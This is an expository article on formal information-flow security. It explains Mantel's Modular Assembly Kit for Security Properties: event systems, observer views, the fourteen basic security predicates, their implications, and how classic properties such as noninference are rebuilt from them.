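# Assembling information-flow security properties from basic security predicates

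## Traces, observers and the problem of composing secure systems

Information-flow security is the branch of computer security that deals with what an observer can learn about secret activity in a system from the behaviour they are allowed to see. It complements access control, which keeps a program without permission away from a secret file but does not stop a program with permission from reading the file and then leaking its contents through some harmless-looking output. Since the early 1980s, researchers have proposed many formal definitions of a system that does not leak in this way. The differences between them are often subtle, and for many of them it is hard to tell whether connecting two systems that each meet the definition produces a system that also meets it.

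The Modular Assembly Kit for Security Properties (MAKS) is Heiko Mantel's framework for addressing both difficulties. It splits the known definitions into small conditions, called basic security predicates, and rebuilds the definitions from them. Mantel published the kit in 2000 with a companion paper on proof methods, followed by a paper on refinement in 2001. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) covers systems built from components, and the mature version of the framework dates from 2003. Grewe, Mantel and colleagues (2018) formalized that version in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and described the work in *I-MAKS*.

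### Events, traces and event systems

An *event* is an atomic action of a system, at whatever level of detail the modeller has chosen: sending a message, receiving one, some internal step. Two events will do for most of what follows. Let h be a secret instruction that a privileged user gives to a system, and let l be a message that the system prints on a public screen. (The letters stand for "high" and "low", the usual words for secret and public.)

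A *trace* is a finite sequence of events in the order they happen. In the trace ⟨h.l⟩ the instruction arrives before the message appears, and in ⟨l.h⟩ it arrives after. The empty trace is ⟨⟩. Events may repeat, so even the two events h and l give infinitely many traces. E* is the set of all traces over a set of events E.

*Projection* deletes every event outside a given set and keeps the rest in order. τ|L denotes the projection of the trace τ to the set L. Projecting either ⟨h.l⟩ or ⟨l.h⟩ to {l} gives ⟨l⟩, so someone who has only the projection cannot recover the order of the two events.

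A set of traces is *prefix-closed* if it contains every beginning of every trace in it. The set {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨h.l⟩} is prefix-closed, but {⟨⟩, ⟨h.l⟩} is not, because it lacks ⟨h⟩, which a run must reach before ⟨h.l⟩. Traces in this framework therefore record partial runs as well as complete ones.

An *event system* puts these pieces together. It is a tuple (E, I, O, Tr), where E is a set of events, I ⊆ E holds the inputs, O ⊆ E holds the outputs, no event is both, and Tr ⊆ E* is a prefix-closed set of possible traces. Events in neither I nor O are internal. Here is a very small one, which will be useful below under the name Echo:

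E = {h, l}, I = {h}, O = {l}, Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨h.l⟩}

Echo accepts one secret instruction and may then print its message. The model lists the runs that can happen but not their probabilities, which is why the literature calls properties defined on it *possibilistic*. Echo also refuses a second h, which many earlier authors would not have allowed. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, for instance, require input totality, which means that a system must accept every input at every moment. The reason is that a refusal can itself be a signal to whoever is sending the input. Mantel dropped the rule as too restrictive, so MAKS requires totality only as an extra condition in particular theorems.

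### What an observer can infer

The observer in this setting sees the events in some set L and none of the others. After a run τ, the observer has seen τ|L. Grewe and colleagues add a worst-case assumption, that the observer also knows how the system works in principle, and the model takes this to mean knowing Tr. From an observation ν the observer can then work out the set

{τ ∈ Tr | τ|L = ν}

which contains every run that could have produced what was seen. Anything true of all the traces in this set is something the observer now knows. (MAKS refines the split into seen and unseen events into a three-way division, the view.)

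Suppose L = {l} and the system is Echo. An observer who sees ⟨l⟩ concludes that the secret instruction h arrived, because ⟨h.l⟩ is the only trace that fits. The secret leaks even though access control worked perfectly and the observer never saw h.

Let Murmur be the same system with the trace ⟨l⟩ added, so that Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨l⟩, ⟨h.l⟩} and the message can also appear without h. The observation ⟨l⟩ now fits both ⟨l⟩ and ⟨h.l⟩, and the observation ⟨⟩ fits both ⟨⟩ and ⟨h⟩, so the observer can never tell whether h has happened. Both systems allow the run ⟨h.l⟩, but it gives the secret away only in Echo, where ⟨l⟩ is not possible. Inspecting that run alone therefore can't show which system leaks.

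Security conditions of this kind therefore have the form "if these traces are possible, those must be possible as well". Grewe and colleagues call them *closure properties*, and define a closure property as a property P of trace sets such that every Tr ⊆ E* has a superset Tr′ for which P(Tr′) holds. One can therefore always repair a violation by adding traces, as adding ⟨l⟩ repaired Echo. This is odd for a correctness condition, because a system with fewer possible behaviours is usually safer.

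Because of this oddity, security is not a property in the sense used by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, as McLean (1994) showed in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*. Their standard framework for specifying programs identifies a property with a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces lie in the set. If security were such a property, all four traces of Murmur, which is secure, would lie in the set. Echo's three traces are among those four, so Echo would be secure too, and it isn't. McLean's own argument starts from the system in which every trace is possible, which leaks nothing, and keeps only the traces in which each secret input reappears as public output one step later.

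Every property in Alpern and Schneider's sense combines a safety property (roughly, nothing bad ever happens) with a liveness property (something good eventually happens). The theory of building large systems from parts is well developed for such properties. In particular, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's composition principle lets an engineer determine from the components' specifications whether the whole system meets its own specification. The principle does not apply directly to information-flow properties because they are outside its domain.

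A property of single traces might still serve as a substitute. Abadi and Lamport had noticed that average response time over all runs is also not a property of traces, but that the average over one long run is, and that it is a good enough replacement. McLean considers a similar approach for security, in which a trace is secure if its public events do not help anyone compute its secret inputs. He defines "help" using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of a sequence's shortest description. He rejects the approach because it gives up the simplicity that makes possibilistic definitions attractive. This is a judgement about convenience and carries less weight than the subset argument, which is a proof.

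### Joining components

Without a ready-made theory, the behaviour of closure properties under composition has to be worked out from the definition of composition itself. Two event systems ES₁ = (E₁, I₁, O₁, Tr₁) and ES₂ = (E₂, I₂, O₂, Tr₂) are composable if

E₁ ∩ E₂ ⊆ (O₁ ∩ I₂) ∪ (O₂ ∩ I₁)

so every event that they share is an output of one and an input of the other. Their *parallel composition* ES₁ ∥ ES₂ is the event system (E, I, O, Tr) with

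- E = E₁ ∪ E₂
- I = (I₁ \ O₂) ∪ (I₂ \ O₁)
- O = (O₁ \ I₂) ∪ (O₂ \ I₁)
- Tr = {τ ∈ E* | τ|E₁ ∈ Tr₁ and τ|E₂ ∈ Tr₂}

The second and third lines turn the shared events into internal events of the whole. The last line makes a sequence a possible trace of the whole exactly when its projection to each component's events is a possible trace of that component. A shared event must happen in both components at once, so if one cannot take part, the other has to wait.

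For example, one relay receives h and passes on m, with Tr₁ = {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨h.m⟩}. A second relay receives m and prints l, with Tr₂ = {⟨⟩, ⟨m⟩, ⟨m.l⟩}. In their composition, h is still an input and l an output, but m becomes internal. The possible traces are ⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨h.m⟩ and ⟨h.m.l⟩. The sequence ⟨h.l⟩ is impossible because its projection to {m, l} is ⟨l⟩, and the second relay cannot print l before receiving m.

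If the second relay listened for some other event n instead of m, the two relays would share no events. Every interleaving of a trace of one with a trace of the other would then be possible, giving nineteen traces instead of four. Connecting components thus removes some combinations of behaviour, while closure properties require certain traces to be present, which begins to explain why composition and closure properties are hard to combine.

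How serious the problem is depends on how the components are connected, and Mantel defines some restricted forms of composition. A composition is a *product* if the components share no events (E₁ ∩ E₂ = ∅), like the relays with m and n. It is a *relaxed cascade* if the first component receives no input from the second (I₁ ∩ O₂ = ∅), though the first may send events to the second. The original pair of relays is a relaxed cascade. It also meets the stricter definition of a plain cascade, in which the outputs of the first component are exactly the inputs of the second (O₁ = I₂). The relaxed form lets both components communicate with the environment as well. In *general composition*, events may run in both directions. If the second relay sent an acknowledgement back to the first, this feedback would mean that the pair was no longer a relaxed cascade.

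### From noninterference to its rivals

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave the first influential definition of information-flow security. It used not trace sets but a state machine with users who issue commands. One group of users G is *noninterfering* with another group G′ if nothing that G does affects what G′ sees. Formally, for every command sequence w, each user in G′ must see the same output after w as after w with all of G's commands deleted. The same test works for a set of commands in place of G. For example, if a file does not exist at the start, and the commands for creating, writing, modifying and deleting it do not interfere with some user, then the system will always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone has done.

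The test relies on determinism. In Goguen and Meseguer's machines, the current state, the user and the command determine the next state, so each sequence of commands leads to a single output for the test to compare. A nondeterministic system can produce different outputs for the same commands. Specifications are often deliberately nondeterministic to leave choices to the programmer, and distributed systems are nondeterministic because nobody controls the order in which messages arrive.

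Researchers extended the idea in several ways, beginning with David Sutherland's nondeducibility (1986). Daryl McCullough's generalized noninterference (1987) requires that if one inserts or deletes secret inputs in a possible trace, some adjustment of the secret outputs makes the result possible again. Colin O'Halloran's noninference (1990) requires that a possible trace stay possible when all its secret events are deleted. McLean's separability (1994) requires that every secret behaviour be compatible with every public one, in every interleaving, as if two unconnected machines were running side by side.

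None of these definitions has become standard, and a simple example helps to explain why. Zakinthinos and Lee describe a system whose only secret activity is to copy all public outputs to a protected archive. Nothing flows from secret users to public ones, so the system ought to count as secure. It fails separability, however, because the archive's contents depend on what the public users did. Noninference also has trouble with such secret outputs. McLean finds noninference too weak in general as well, since it permits an added secret input to change what the public users see. Zakinthinos and Lee responded with another definition, the perfect security property, and argued that it is the weakest one under which no information flows from secret to public users.

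Composition made the choice harder still. Mantel credits McCullough's *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) with the first demonstration that composition can fail to preserve possibilistic properties. Two components can each satisfy generalized noninterference and form a system that does not, and the same example shows that nondeducibility is not preserved either. McCullough proposed a stronger property, restrictiveness, which composition does preserve, and in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) he recommended it as a security policy partly for that reason. Johnson and Thayer had already found in 1988 that restrictiveness is stronger than composability requires, and had proposed the weaker forward correctability in its place. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) instead kept noninterference and restricted how components are connected, proving McCullough's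 conjecture that the property composes as long as there is no feedback.

By the mid-1990s there were many results but little that connected them. McLean complained in 1994 that almost nothing was known about mixed cases, such as a component with Sutherland's property feeding one that satisfies restrictiveness. His framework treated many properties as closure under functions that interleave two traces. He used it to answer many of these questions, but it could not express forward correctability. In 2002 Mantel still found the known results "only loosely connected", with a different proof technique for almost every one.

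His remedy introduces a second kind of composition, which is easy to confuse with the first. Joining components, ES₁ ∥ ES₂, produces a larger system, while conjoining predicates, P ∧ Q, produces a stricter requirement on a single system. Mantel calls the two notions orthogonal, and the assembly kit uses the second to analyze the first. If a security property is the conjunction of P and Q, one can check separately whether each predicate still holds when components are joined, although the answer for one sometimes depends on the components also satisfying the other.

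## The fourteen basic security predicates

The mature version of MAKS, presented by Mantel (2003) in *A uniform framework for the formal specification and verification of information flow*, separates an observer's view from the definition of secrecy. The *view* specifies what the observer can see and what they must not find out, which differ from one application to the next. The definition of secrecy for a given view varies much less, and MAKS assembles it from basic security predicates. Each predicate takes the view as a parameter, so the same fourteen predicates can be used for any system.

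### Views

A view on a set of events E is a triple (V, N, C) of disjoint sets whose union is E. V holds the *visible* events, which the observer sees. C holds the *confidential* events, which the observer does not see and must not be able to draw conclusions about. N holds the remaining events, which the observer does not see but which need not be secret.

The older definitions divided events into L and H and had no separate place for such events. The archive system that Zakinthinos and Lee described shows why a third class helps. Public users cannot read the copies in the archive, so the copying events do not belong in V. But the copies only repeat what those users have already seen, and there is no reason to stop them from working out that the copying took place, so the copying events fit naturally in N.

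Two views are common. In (L, ∅, H), every event that the observer cannot see is confidential. In (L, H \ I, H ∩ I), only the secret inputs are confidential, while secret outputs and internal steps go into N. The reasoning behind the second view is that secrets enter a system through its inputs, so the other secret events matter only if they reveal an input. Events in N still get some indirect protection. If an event n in N happens only after a confidential event h, an observer who deduces that n occurred can also deduce that h occurred, which the predicates are meant to prevent.

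A system with many groups of users needs a view for each group. In *An Isabelle/HOL Formalization of the Modular Assembly Kit for Security Properties*, Bračevac, Gay and colleagues derive these views from a *flow policy*. For every ordered pair of groups, the policy specifies whether the first group's events are visible to the second, confidential for it, or neither. Each group's own events are visible to it. In a group's view, V contains the events visible to the group, C those confidential for it, and N the rest. If there are only two groups and the privileged one may see everything, its view has an empty C, so only the public group's view imposes a nontrivial requirement.

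The rest of this section uses the example of Murmur, the four-trace system with Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨l⟩, ⟨h.l⟩}, in which the message l can appear with or without the secret instruction h. The view is V = {l}, N = ∅ and C = {h}.

### Perturbation and correction

All fourteen predicates follow one pattern. Deleting or inserting confidential events *perturbs* a possible trace τ into a sequence t, which may or may not be possible. The predicate holds if, for every τ, deleting or inserting N-events can *correct* t to a possible trace τ′. The visible events stay the same throughout, so τ and τ′ look identical to the observer, who cannot rule out τ′.

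Murmur has no N-events and so leaves no room for corrections. To see one at work, add a timer event n and let the system print its message either on instruction or when the timer goes off:

Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨n⟩, ⟨h.l⟩, ⟨n.l⟩}

In this system, called Ticker, n is in N. Deleting h from ⟨h.l⟩ gives ⟨l⟩, which is impossible because the message never appears without a cause. Inserting n corrects it to ⟨n.l⟩, which is possible, so an observer who sees l cannot tell whether the instruction or the timer caused it. If n were in C, this correction would not be allowed. If n were in V, the observer would see whether the timer had gone off, and l without a timer event would reveal that h had occurred.

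We write t ≈ u if t and u differ only in N-events, that is, if t|(V ∪ C) = u|(V ∪ C). Correcting t means finding a possible trace τ′ with τ′ ≈ t, and the predicates differ in where τ′ may depart from t.

A predicate's name has a suffix for the perturbation and a prefix for the permitted corrections. The four perturbations are removing all confidential events (R), deleting the last one (D), inserting one (I) and inserting an admissible one (IA), with "admissible" explained below. Corrections are allowed anywhere (no prefix), nowhere (S, for strict), or only after the point of the perturbation (BS, for backwards-strict, because the past stays fixed). The prefix FC, for forward-correctable, limits corrections further and also limits where the perturbation may occur.

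| Perturbation | Corrections anywhere | None | Only afterwards | Forward-correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all | R | SR | – | – |
| Delete the last | D | SD | BSD | FCD |
| Insert | I | SI | BSI | FCI |
| Insert if admissible | IA | SIA | BSIA | FCIA |

Four perturbations and four kinds of correction would make sixteen predicates, but two cells are empty, probably because "only afterwards" must refer to a single point in the trace and removal can change a trace in many places. The fourteen predicates are counted as schemes rather than individual conditions, since those in the last row and the last column have further parameters.

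### Deleting: the observer cannot tell that a secret event happened

The simplest predicate is removal:

**R:** ∀τ ∈ Tr. ∃τ′ ∈ Tr. (τ′|C = ⟨⟩ ∧ τ′|V = τ|V)

R holds if every possible run looks the same as some possible run that contains no confidential events. Murmur satisfies R because ⟨h⟩ looks like ⟨⟩ and ⟨h.l⟩ looks like ⟨l⟩.

Under R the observer can never be sure that anything confidential happened. They may still learn something about how much happened. Consider a system with Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨l⟩, ⟨h.h⟩, ⟨h.h.l⟩}, which prints its message after no instructions or after two. R holds, since ⟨l⟩ is possible. But an observer who sees l knows that the number of instructions was not one. Deletion rules this out by taking away confidential events one at a time, starting from the end. Backwards-strict deletion is

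**BSD:** for every c ∈ C and all β, α ∈ E* with α|C = ⟨⟩: if β.⟨c⟩.α ∈ Tr, then β.α′ ∈ Tr for some α′ ≈ α

The formula splits a run at its last confidential event c, with β before it and α after it. If the run is possible, the system must also be able to go through β, skip c, and continue with some α′ that differs from α at most in N-events. In the two-instruction system, deleting the last h from ⟨h.h.l⟩ gives ⟨h.l⟩, which is impossible, so BSD fails. Murmur has only two runs to check. Deleting h turns ⟨h⟩ into ⟨⟩ and ⟨h.l⟩ into ⟨l⟩. Both resulting runs are possible, so BSD holds.

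The unprefixed predicate D also allows changes to β. D and BSD differ on a system with Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨l⟩, ⟨n⟩, ⟨n.h⟩, ⟨n.h.l⟩}, where n is again in N. The system either prints its message at once or takes an internal step n, after which it prints only on instruction. Deleting h from ⟨n.h.l⟩ leaves ⟨n.l⟩, which is not a possible trace. D holds because it also permits removing n, which gives the possible trace ⟨l⟩. BSD fails because n comes before the deleted event and must stay.

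Someone who sees only l cannot exploit this, because the system might have printed at once. Someone who also knew about n would know that the instruction had come. *The Framework of Selective Interleaving Functions and the Modular Assembly Kit* (Mantel, 2005) gives two reasons for preferring corrections that come only after the perturbation: they often help a property survive composition, and they prevent some subtle leaks. The underlying idea is that a correction should be an effect of the perturbation and so should not precede it.

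### Inserting: the observer cannot tell that a secret event did not happen

Absence can be as revealing as presence. If a public message appears only when no alarm has gone off, the message gives away the silence of the alarm. The deletion predicates do not cover this, because they only ever take confidential events away. Mantel therefore sorts the predicates into two "dimensions", deletion and insertion. Backwards-strict insertion is

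**BSI:** for every c ∈ C and all β, α ∈ E* with α|C = ⟨⟩: if β.α ∈ Tr, then β.⟨c⟩.α′ ∈ Tr for some α′ ≈ α

If no confidential events occur after a given point in a possible run, then it must be possible for any confidential event c to occur at that point, with no changes to the rest of the run except to its N-events.

Murmur fails when β = ⟨l⟩ and α = ⟨⟩. Inserting h gives ⟨l.h⟩, which is not a possible trace, and N is empty, so no events can be adjusted to correct it. An observer who has seen the message knows that no instruction has arrived since.

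This failure arises because BSI brings back totality for the confidential events in general. If α = ⟨⟩ in the formula, β can be any possible trace. BSI then makes β.⟨c⟩.α′ possible for some α′, and since Tr is prefix-closed, β.⟨c⟩ is possible too. So a system that satisfies BSI must be total in C, meaning that it accepts every confidential event at every moment. The smallest set of traces that contains Murmur's and satisfies BSI is infinite, consisting of all sequences of h and l with at most one l.

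BSD deletes and BSI inserts only one confidential event at a time, always after the other confidential events, but these steps can be repeated. If a system satisfies both, one can take any possible trace, delete its confidential events from last to first, and then insert any sequence of new ones from left to right, at any places among the visible events. Each step yields a possible trace that looks the same to the observer. The observer therefore learns nothing about which confidential events happened, how many there were, or how they were interleaved with the visible ones.

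### Admissible insertions

BSI is too strict for a system that cannot accept every confidential event at every moment. A user cannot log out before logging in, for example, and it is no leak if everybody knows that they have not. The IA predicates therefore insert c only where it is *admissible*. This depends on a parameter ρ, a function that picks out a set of events from the view (written ρ below for the set as well):

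**Adm(β, c):** ∃γ ∈ E*. (γ.⟨c⟩ ∈ Tr ∧ γ|ρ = β|ρ)

The event c is admissible after β if it can happen after some trace γ that matches β on the events in ρ. Backwards-strict insertion of admissible events adds this to the conditions of BSI:

**BSIA:** for every c ∈ C and all β, α ∈ E* with α|C = ⟨⟩ and Adm(β, c): if β.α ∈ Tr, then β.⟨c⟩.α′ ∈ Tr for some α′ ≈ α

The larger ρ is, the more closely γ has to match β, so fewer insertions are admissible and the predicate is weaker. With ρ_E, which covers all events, γ must equal β, and c is admissible only if the system could have performed c at that point. Mantel also discusses ρ_C, which covers only the confidential events, and ρ_UI, which covers the confidential events and the visible events that are user inputs.

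For Murmur, the choice of ρ decides the matter. There are six ways to split a possible trace into β and α with no h in α:

| β | α | After inserting h | Possible? | Admissible under ρ_E? | Admissible under ρ_C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟩ | ⟨⟩ | ⟨h⟩ | yes | yes | yes |
| ⟨⟩ | ⟨l⟩ | ⟨h.l⟩ | yes | yes | yes |
| ⟨l⟩ | ⟨⟩ | ⟨l.h⟩ | no | no | yes |
| ⟨h⟩ | ⟨⟩ | ⟨h.h⟩ | no | no | no |
| ⟨h⟩ | ⟨l⟩ | ⟨h.h.l⟩ | no | no | no |
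| ⟨h.l⟩ | ⟨⟩ | ⟨h.l.h⟩ | no | no | no |

BSI requires a "yes" in the fourth column of every row, and four rows fail. BSIA requires it only in the rows where h is admissible. Under ρ_E these are the first two, so BSIA holds. Under ρ_C, h is also admissible in the row with β = ⟨l⟩. This is because ρ_C ignores the l and so treats ⟨l⟩ like the empty trace, which h can follow. But ⟨l.h⟩ is impossible, so BSIA fails.

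The two results differ because ρ_E and ρ_C reflect different views of what a leak is. Under ρ_E, an observer who has seen l learns only that the system no longer accepts instructions, which they already knew from knowing how the system works. Under ρ_C, what the privileged user can do may depend only on past confidential events. In Murmur it also depends on the public message, so information flows from the public side to the secret side. The perfect security property, which uses ρ_E, and separability, which uses ρ_C, differ on whether such a flow should count against a system, which is also the question behind the archive example. Murmur also fails with ρ_UI, because l is an output and ρ_UI therefore gives the same set as ρ_C. If l were a message typed by a public user, ρ_UI would cover both events and BSIA would hold.

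### Forward-correctable predicates and the remaining definitions

The FC predicates perturb a trace only directly before a visible event. They have three further parameters, all sets of events, which Grewe and colleagues bundle into a single record Γ:

- ∇ (nabla) limits the visible events before which the perturbation takes place.
- Υ (upsilon) limits the confidential events that one deletes or inserts.
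- Δ (delta) limits the N-events that a correction may place between the perturbation and that visible event.

Forward-correctable insertion is then

**FCI:** for every c ∈ C ∩ Υ, every v ∈ V ∩ ∇ and all β, α ∈ E* with α|C = ⟨⟩: if β.⟨v⟩.α ∈ Tr, then β.⟨c⟩.δ.⟨v⟩.α′ ∈ Tr for some δ ∈ (N ∩ Δ)* and some α′ ≈ α

If v can happen after β, then it must also be possible for c to happen after β and before v, with only N-events from Δ allowed between c and v. Corrections after v may use any N-events. If Δ is empty, v must be able to follow c immediately.

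Ticker shows the effect of Δ on deletion. Let ∇ = {l} and Υ = {h}. Deleting h from ⟨h.l⟩ leaves ⟨l⟩, and the only possible trace that looks the same and lacks h is ⟨n.l⟩. FCD holds when Δ = {n}, which allows this correction, and fails when Δ is empty, which does not. BSD holds in both cases.

In Murmur, with the same ∇ and Υ, FCI fails because inserting another h before the message in the trace ⟨h.l⟩ gives the impossible ⟨h.h.l⟩. FCI does not require the insertion of h after l, which broke BSIA under ρ_C, because no visible event follows that h. FCIA therefore holds in Murmur under ρ_C, although BSIA does not.

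The table defines the other nine predicates and gives their results for Murmur. In every row, c is a confidential event, α contains no confidential events, α′ ≈ α, and β′ ≈ β. In the FC rows, v, c and δ have the same restrictions as in FCI, and the results are for ∇ = {l} and Υ = {h}.

| Predicate | If this is possible | then this must be possible (for some α′, β′ or δ where they occur) | In Murmur |
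|---|---|---|---|
| SR | any trace τ | τ without its confidential events | holds |
| D | β.⟨c⟩.α | β′.α′ | holds |
| SD | β.⟨c⟩.α | β.α | holds |
| FCD | β.⟨c.v⟩.α | β.δ.⟨v⟩.α′ | holds |
| I | β.α | β′.⟨c⟩.α′ | fails |
| SI | β.α | β.⟨c⟩.α | fails |
| IA | β.α, with c admissible after β | β′.⟨c⟩.α′ | holds for ρ_E, fails for ρ_C |
| SIA | β.α, with c admissible after β | β.⟨c⟩.α | holds for ρ_E, fails for ρ_C |
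| FCIA | β.⟨v⟩.α, with c admissible after β | β.⟨c⟩.δ.⟨v⟩.α′ | holds for both |

### Which predicates imply which

Many of the predicates are stronger versions of others, and Bračevac and colleagues prove the implications in Isabelle/HOL. For one and the same view, the deletion side has

- SD ⇒ BSD ⇒ D ⇒ R
- SD ⇒ SR ⇒ R
- SD ⇒ FCD

and the insertion side has

- SI ⇒ BSI ⇒ I
- SIA ⇒ BSIA ⇒ IA
- SI ⇒ SIA, BSI ⇒ BSIA, I ⇒ IA and FCI ⇒ FCIA
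- SI ⇒ FCI and SIA ⇒ FCIA

Most of the implications between these predicates are easy to see. A predicate is stronger if it permits fewer corrections or requires more insertions. D implies R because one can repeatedly delete the last confidential event until none remain.

BSD implies FCD whenever N ⊆ Δ. Suppose BSD holds and β.⟨c.v⟩.α is possible. Then there is also a possible trace that starts with β, omits c and still contains v, perhaps with some N-events before v. FCD allows these N-events only if they lie in Δ, which N ⊆ Δ guarantees. BSI and BSIA imply FCI and FCIA under the same condition. Without it, BSD may not imply FCD, as Ticker with an empty Δ shows.

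Neither dimension implies the other. Murmur satisfies every deletion predicate but fails I, SI and BSI. Conversely, suppose Echo accepted any number of instructions at any time and printed only after at least one of them. Adding an h to a possible trace would always give another possible trace, so even SI would hold. But l could occur only after an instruction, so R would fail, and so would SR, D, BSD and SD, which all imply R.

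Each strict predicate is equivalent to another basic predicate under a different view. SD for the view (V, N, C) is equivalent to BSD for the view (V ∪ N, ∅, C), and SR, SI and SIA correspond to R, BSI and BSIA in the same way (for SIA, ρ must select the same events in both views). A system is therefore strictly secure if it is secure against an observer who sees everything except the secrets. When N is empty, as in Murmur, the prefixes S and BS make no difference.

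If a change of view moves some events from V to N, so that the observer no longer sees them, a system that satisfied R, D, BSD, I, BSI or SI still does. The IA predicates also carry over, provided that ρ does not shrink. This is expected, because an observer who sees less should not be able to deduce more.

Moving events from C to N looks just as harmless, since it only lifts a requirement of secrecy. For R, D and BSD it is harmless. For the insertion predicates, the theorems require that C stay the same, and a small example shows why. Let c and d be confidential and v visible, and suppose that v can happen only if the very first confidential event was a d:

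Tr = {⟨⟩} ∪ {⟨c⟩.t | t ∈ {c, d}*} ∪ {⟨d⟩.t | t ∈ {c, d, v}*}

BSI holds, because it inserts an event only after all the existing confidential ones, and if there are none, no v has happened either. If we move d to N, the trace ⟨d.v⟩ no longer contains any confidential event, so BSI requires that c can be inserted at the very front. But v can never happen in a trace that begins with c, and no change to the d's can fix this. BSI therefore fails, though the only change was to declare that d is not a secret. An observer who sees v can work out that c did not come first. They could also do so when d was confidential, but BSI did not test for it then because it only considered inserting c after d.

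This is a weakness of BSI used alone. If a system also satisfies BSD for the original view, one can first delete the d's that come after the chosen point and then insert c, so BSI still holds after the change.

### Predicates that hold for free

In some cases a predicate holds whatever the system does. If C is empty, all fourteen hold, because there is nothing to perturb.

If V is empty, the observer sees nothing and should learn nothing, but not all the predicates hold automatically. R, D, BSD and FCD hold because, after deleting c from β.⟨c⟩.α, one can stop at β, which is possible by prefix closure, and no visible events remain to be accounted for. FCI and FCIA hold because there is no visible event before which to insert anything. I and BSI need a further condition. Bračevac and colleagues prove that totality in C is sufficient for both, and by the argument given earlier it is also necessary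 for BSI. Murmur would fail BSI even if the observer saw nothing, because it cannot accept a second h. IA and BSIA hold if ρ covers at least C and N, because an event is then admissible only where the system can perform it.

The strict predicates are again the exception. They treat N-events as visible, so they can fail even when V is empty. For example, with V empty, a system with Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨c⟩, ⟨c.n⟩} fails SR because removing c from ⟨c.n⟩ leaves ⟨n⟩, which is not in Tr.

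The FC predicates also hold trivially if ∇ or Υ is empty, so the choice of these parameters needs some care. Forward correctability sets both to the system's inputs. In Murmur the only visible event is an output, so FCD and FCI hold trivially. Such a result is useful when designing a system out of components, but it gives no information about how the component behaves.

### What makes a condition a basic predicate

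Mantel's *Possibilistic definitions of security* (2000) presented the framework as open, with a general schema for adding new predicates. Mantel's 2005 paper mentions extensions for declassification (the deliberate release of some secret information) and for encrypted communication. According to the talk abstract *Characteristics of Basic Security Predicates*, practical use of the framework showed that the classical predicates are not always sufficient, and the extensions appeared without any criteria for what counts as a basic predicate.

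Grewe and colleagues formally define a basic security predicate as a function that maps each view to a closure property (a condition that one can always meet by adding traces). They express this in Isabelle/HOL as a condition called BSP_valid and prove that all fourteen predicates meet it.

The condition is much weaker than it looks, because P is a closure property exactly if it holds for E*, the system that can produce every trace over E. If P is a closure property, then E* has a superset that satisfies P, which must be E* itself because nothing more can be added to it. Conversely, if P holds for E*, then every set of traces has a superset that satisfies P, namely E*. The Isabelle version is weaker still, because it does not require the added traces to consist of events in E.

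Many conditions pass this test, including some that have nothing to do with secrets, such as "if ⟨l⟩ is possible, then so is ⟨l.l⟩", and some that every system satisfies. The test excludes any requirement that something must *not* be possible, such as "h never happens", because adding traces cannot repair a violation. It also guarantees that any collection of closure properties is consistent, since E* satisfies them all. For the same reason, a conjunction of basic predicates also passes, so the test does not distinguish basic predicates from the properties built from them.

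The fourteen predicates perturb only confidential events, correct only N-events and leave visible events unchanged. These features make them useful but are not part of the formal criterion. Mantel calls leaving visible events unchanged a convention, and calls the predicates "primitive" without defining the word.

Zakinthinos and Lee give a stricter definition. They group together all possible traces with the same sequence of public events, and define a security property as a predicate that must hold for every such group. This confines the definition to comparing traces that the observer cannot tell apart. R, BSD and BSI fit, because the trace they start from and the trace they require always look the same to the observer. Admissible insertions do not always fit. In Murmur, h is admissible after ⟨l⟩ under ρ_C because of the trace ⟨h⟩, in which the observer sees nothing and which therefore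 belongs to a different group. Mantel points out that Zakinthinos and Lee had to violate their own schema to express separability and the perfect security property, both of which rely on admissible insertion. The looser definition in MAKS admits them without special treatment, and leaves it to whoever proposes a new predicate to show that it is useful.

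## Building known security properties from the predicates

To specify an *information-flow property* in MAKS, one chooses a set VS of views and a set BSPS of basic security predicates. A system satisfies the property if every predicate in BSPS holds for every view in VS.

For example, let BSPS contain BSD and BSIA with ρ_E. Murmur, the system with Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨l⟩, ⟨h.l⟩}, satisfies both for the view ({l}, ∅, {h}), in which the instruction h is secret. It fails BSIA for the swapped view ({h}, ∅, {l}), in which the observer sees instructions and the message l is secret. Since ⟨h⟩ and ⟨l⟩ are possible traces, BSIA also requires ⟨l.h⟩, which is not in Tr. An observer who sees an instruction therefore knows that the message did not come before it. Murmur fails if VS contains both views.

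### The two standard views

The best-known properties each need only one view, either the *all-secret view* (L, ∅, H) or the *secret-inputs view* (L, H \ I, H ∩ I), where L is the set of public events, H the set of secret events and I the set of inputs.

The choice between them can decide whether a system counts as secure. Consider a system called Journal, which prints a public message l and must copy it to a protected journal (event a) before it can print again:

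Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨l⟩, ⟨l.a⟩, ⟨l.a.l⟩}

An observer who sees two messages knows that a happened. Under the all-secret view this is a leak, and R fails because ⟨l.l⟩ is impossible. Under the secret-inputs view there are no confidential events, so every predicate holds. The second result seems right here, for the same reason as in the archive example.

In other systems the second verdict is wrong. Suppose a device generates one of two secret keys, k₀ or k₁, and then prints p₀ or p₁ to match:

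Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨k₀⟩, ⟨k₁⟩, ⟨k₀.p₀⟩, ⟨k₁.p₁⟩}

The device has no inputs, so it passes every test under the secret-inputs view, even though its public output reveals the key. The all-secret view detects the leak because ⟨p₀⟩ is impossible. The secret-inputs view is therefore suitable only if all secrets come from outside the system.

### Eight properties and their parts

The table gives each property's original requirement, then its view and predicates.

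| Property | Original requirement | View | Predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninference (NF) | A possible trace stays possible without its secret events. | all-secret | R |
| Generalized noninference (GNF) | For every possible trace, some possible trace has the same public events and no secret inputs. | secret-inputs | R |
| Generalized noninterference (GNI) | If one alters the secret inputs of a possible trace, changes to the other secret events after that point can make it possible again. | secret-inputs | BSD, BSI |
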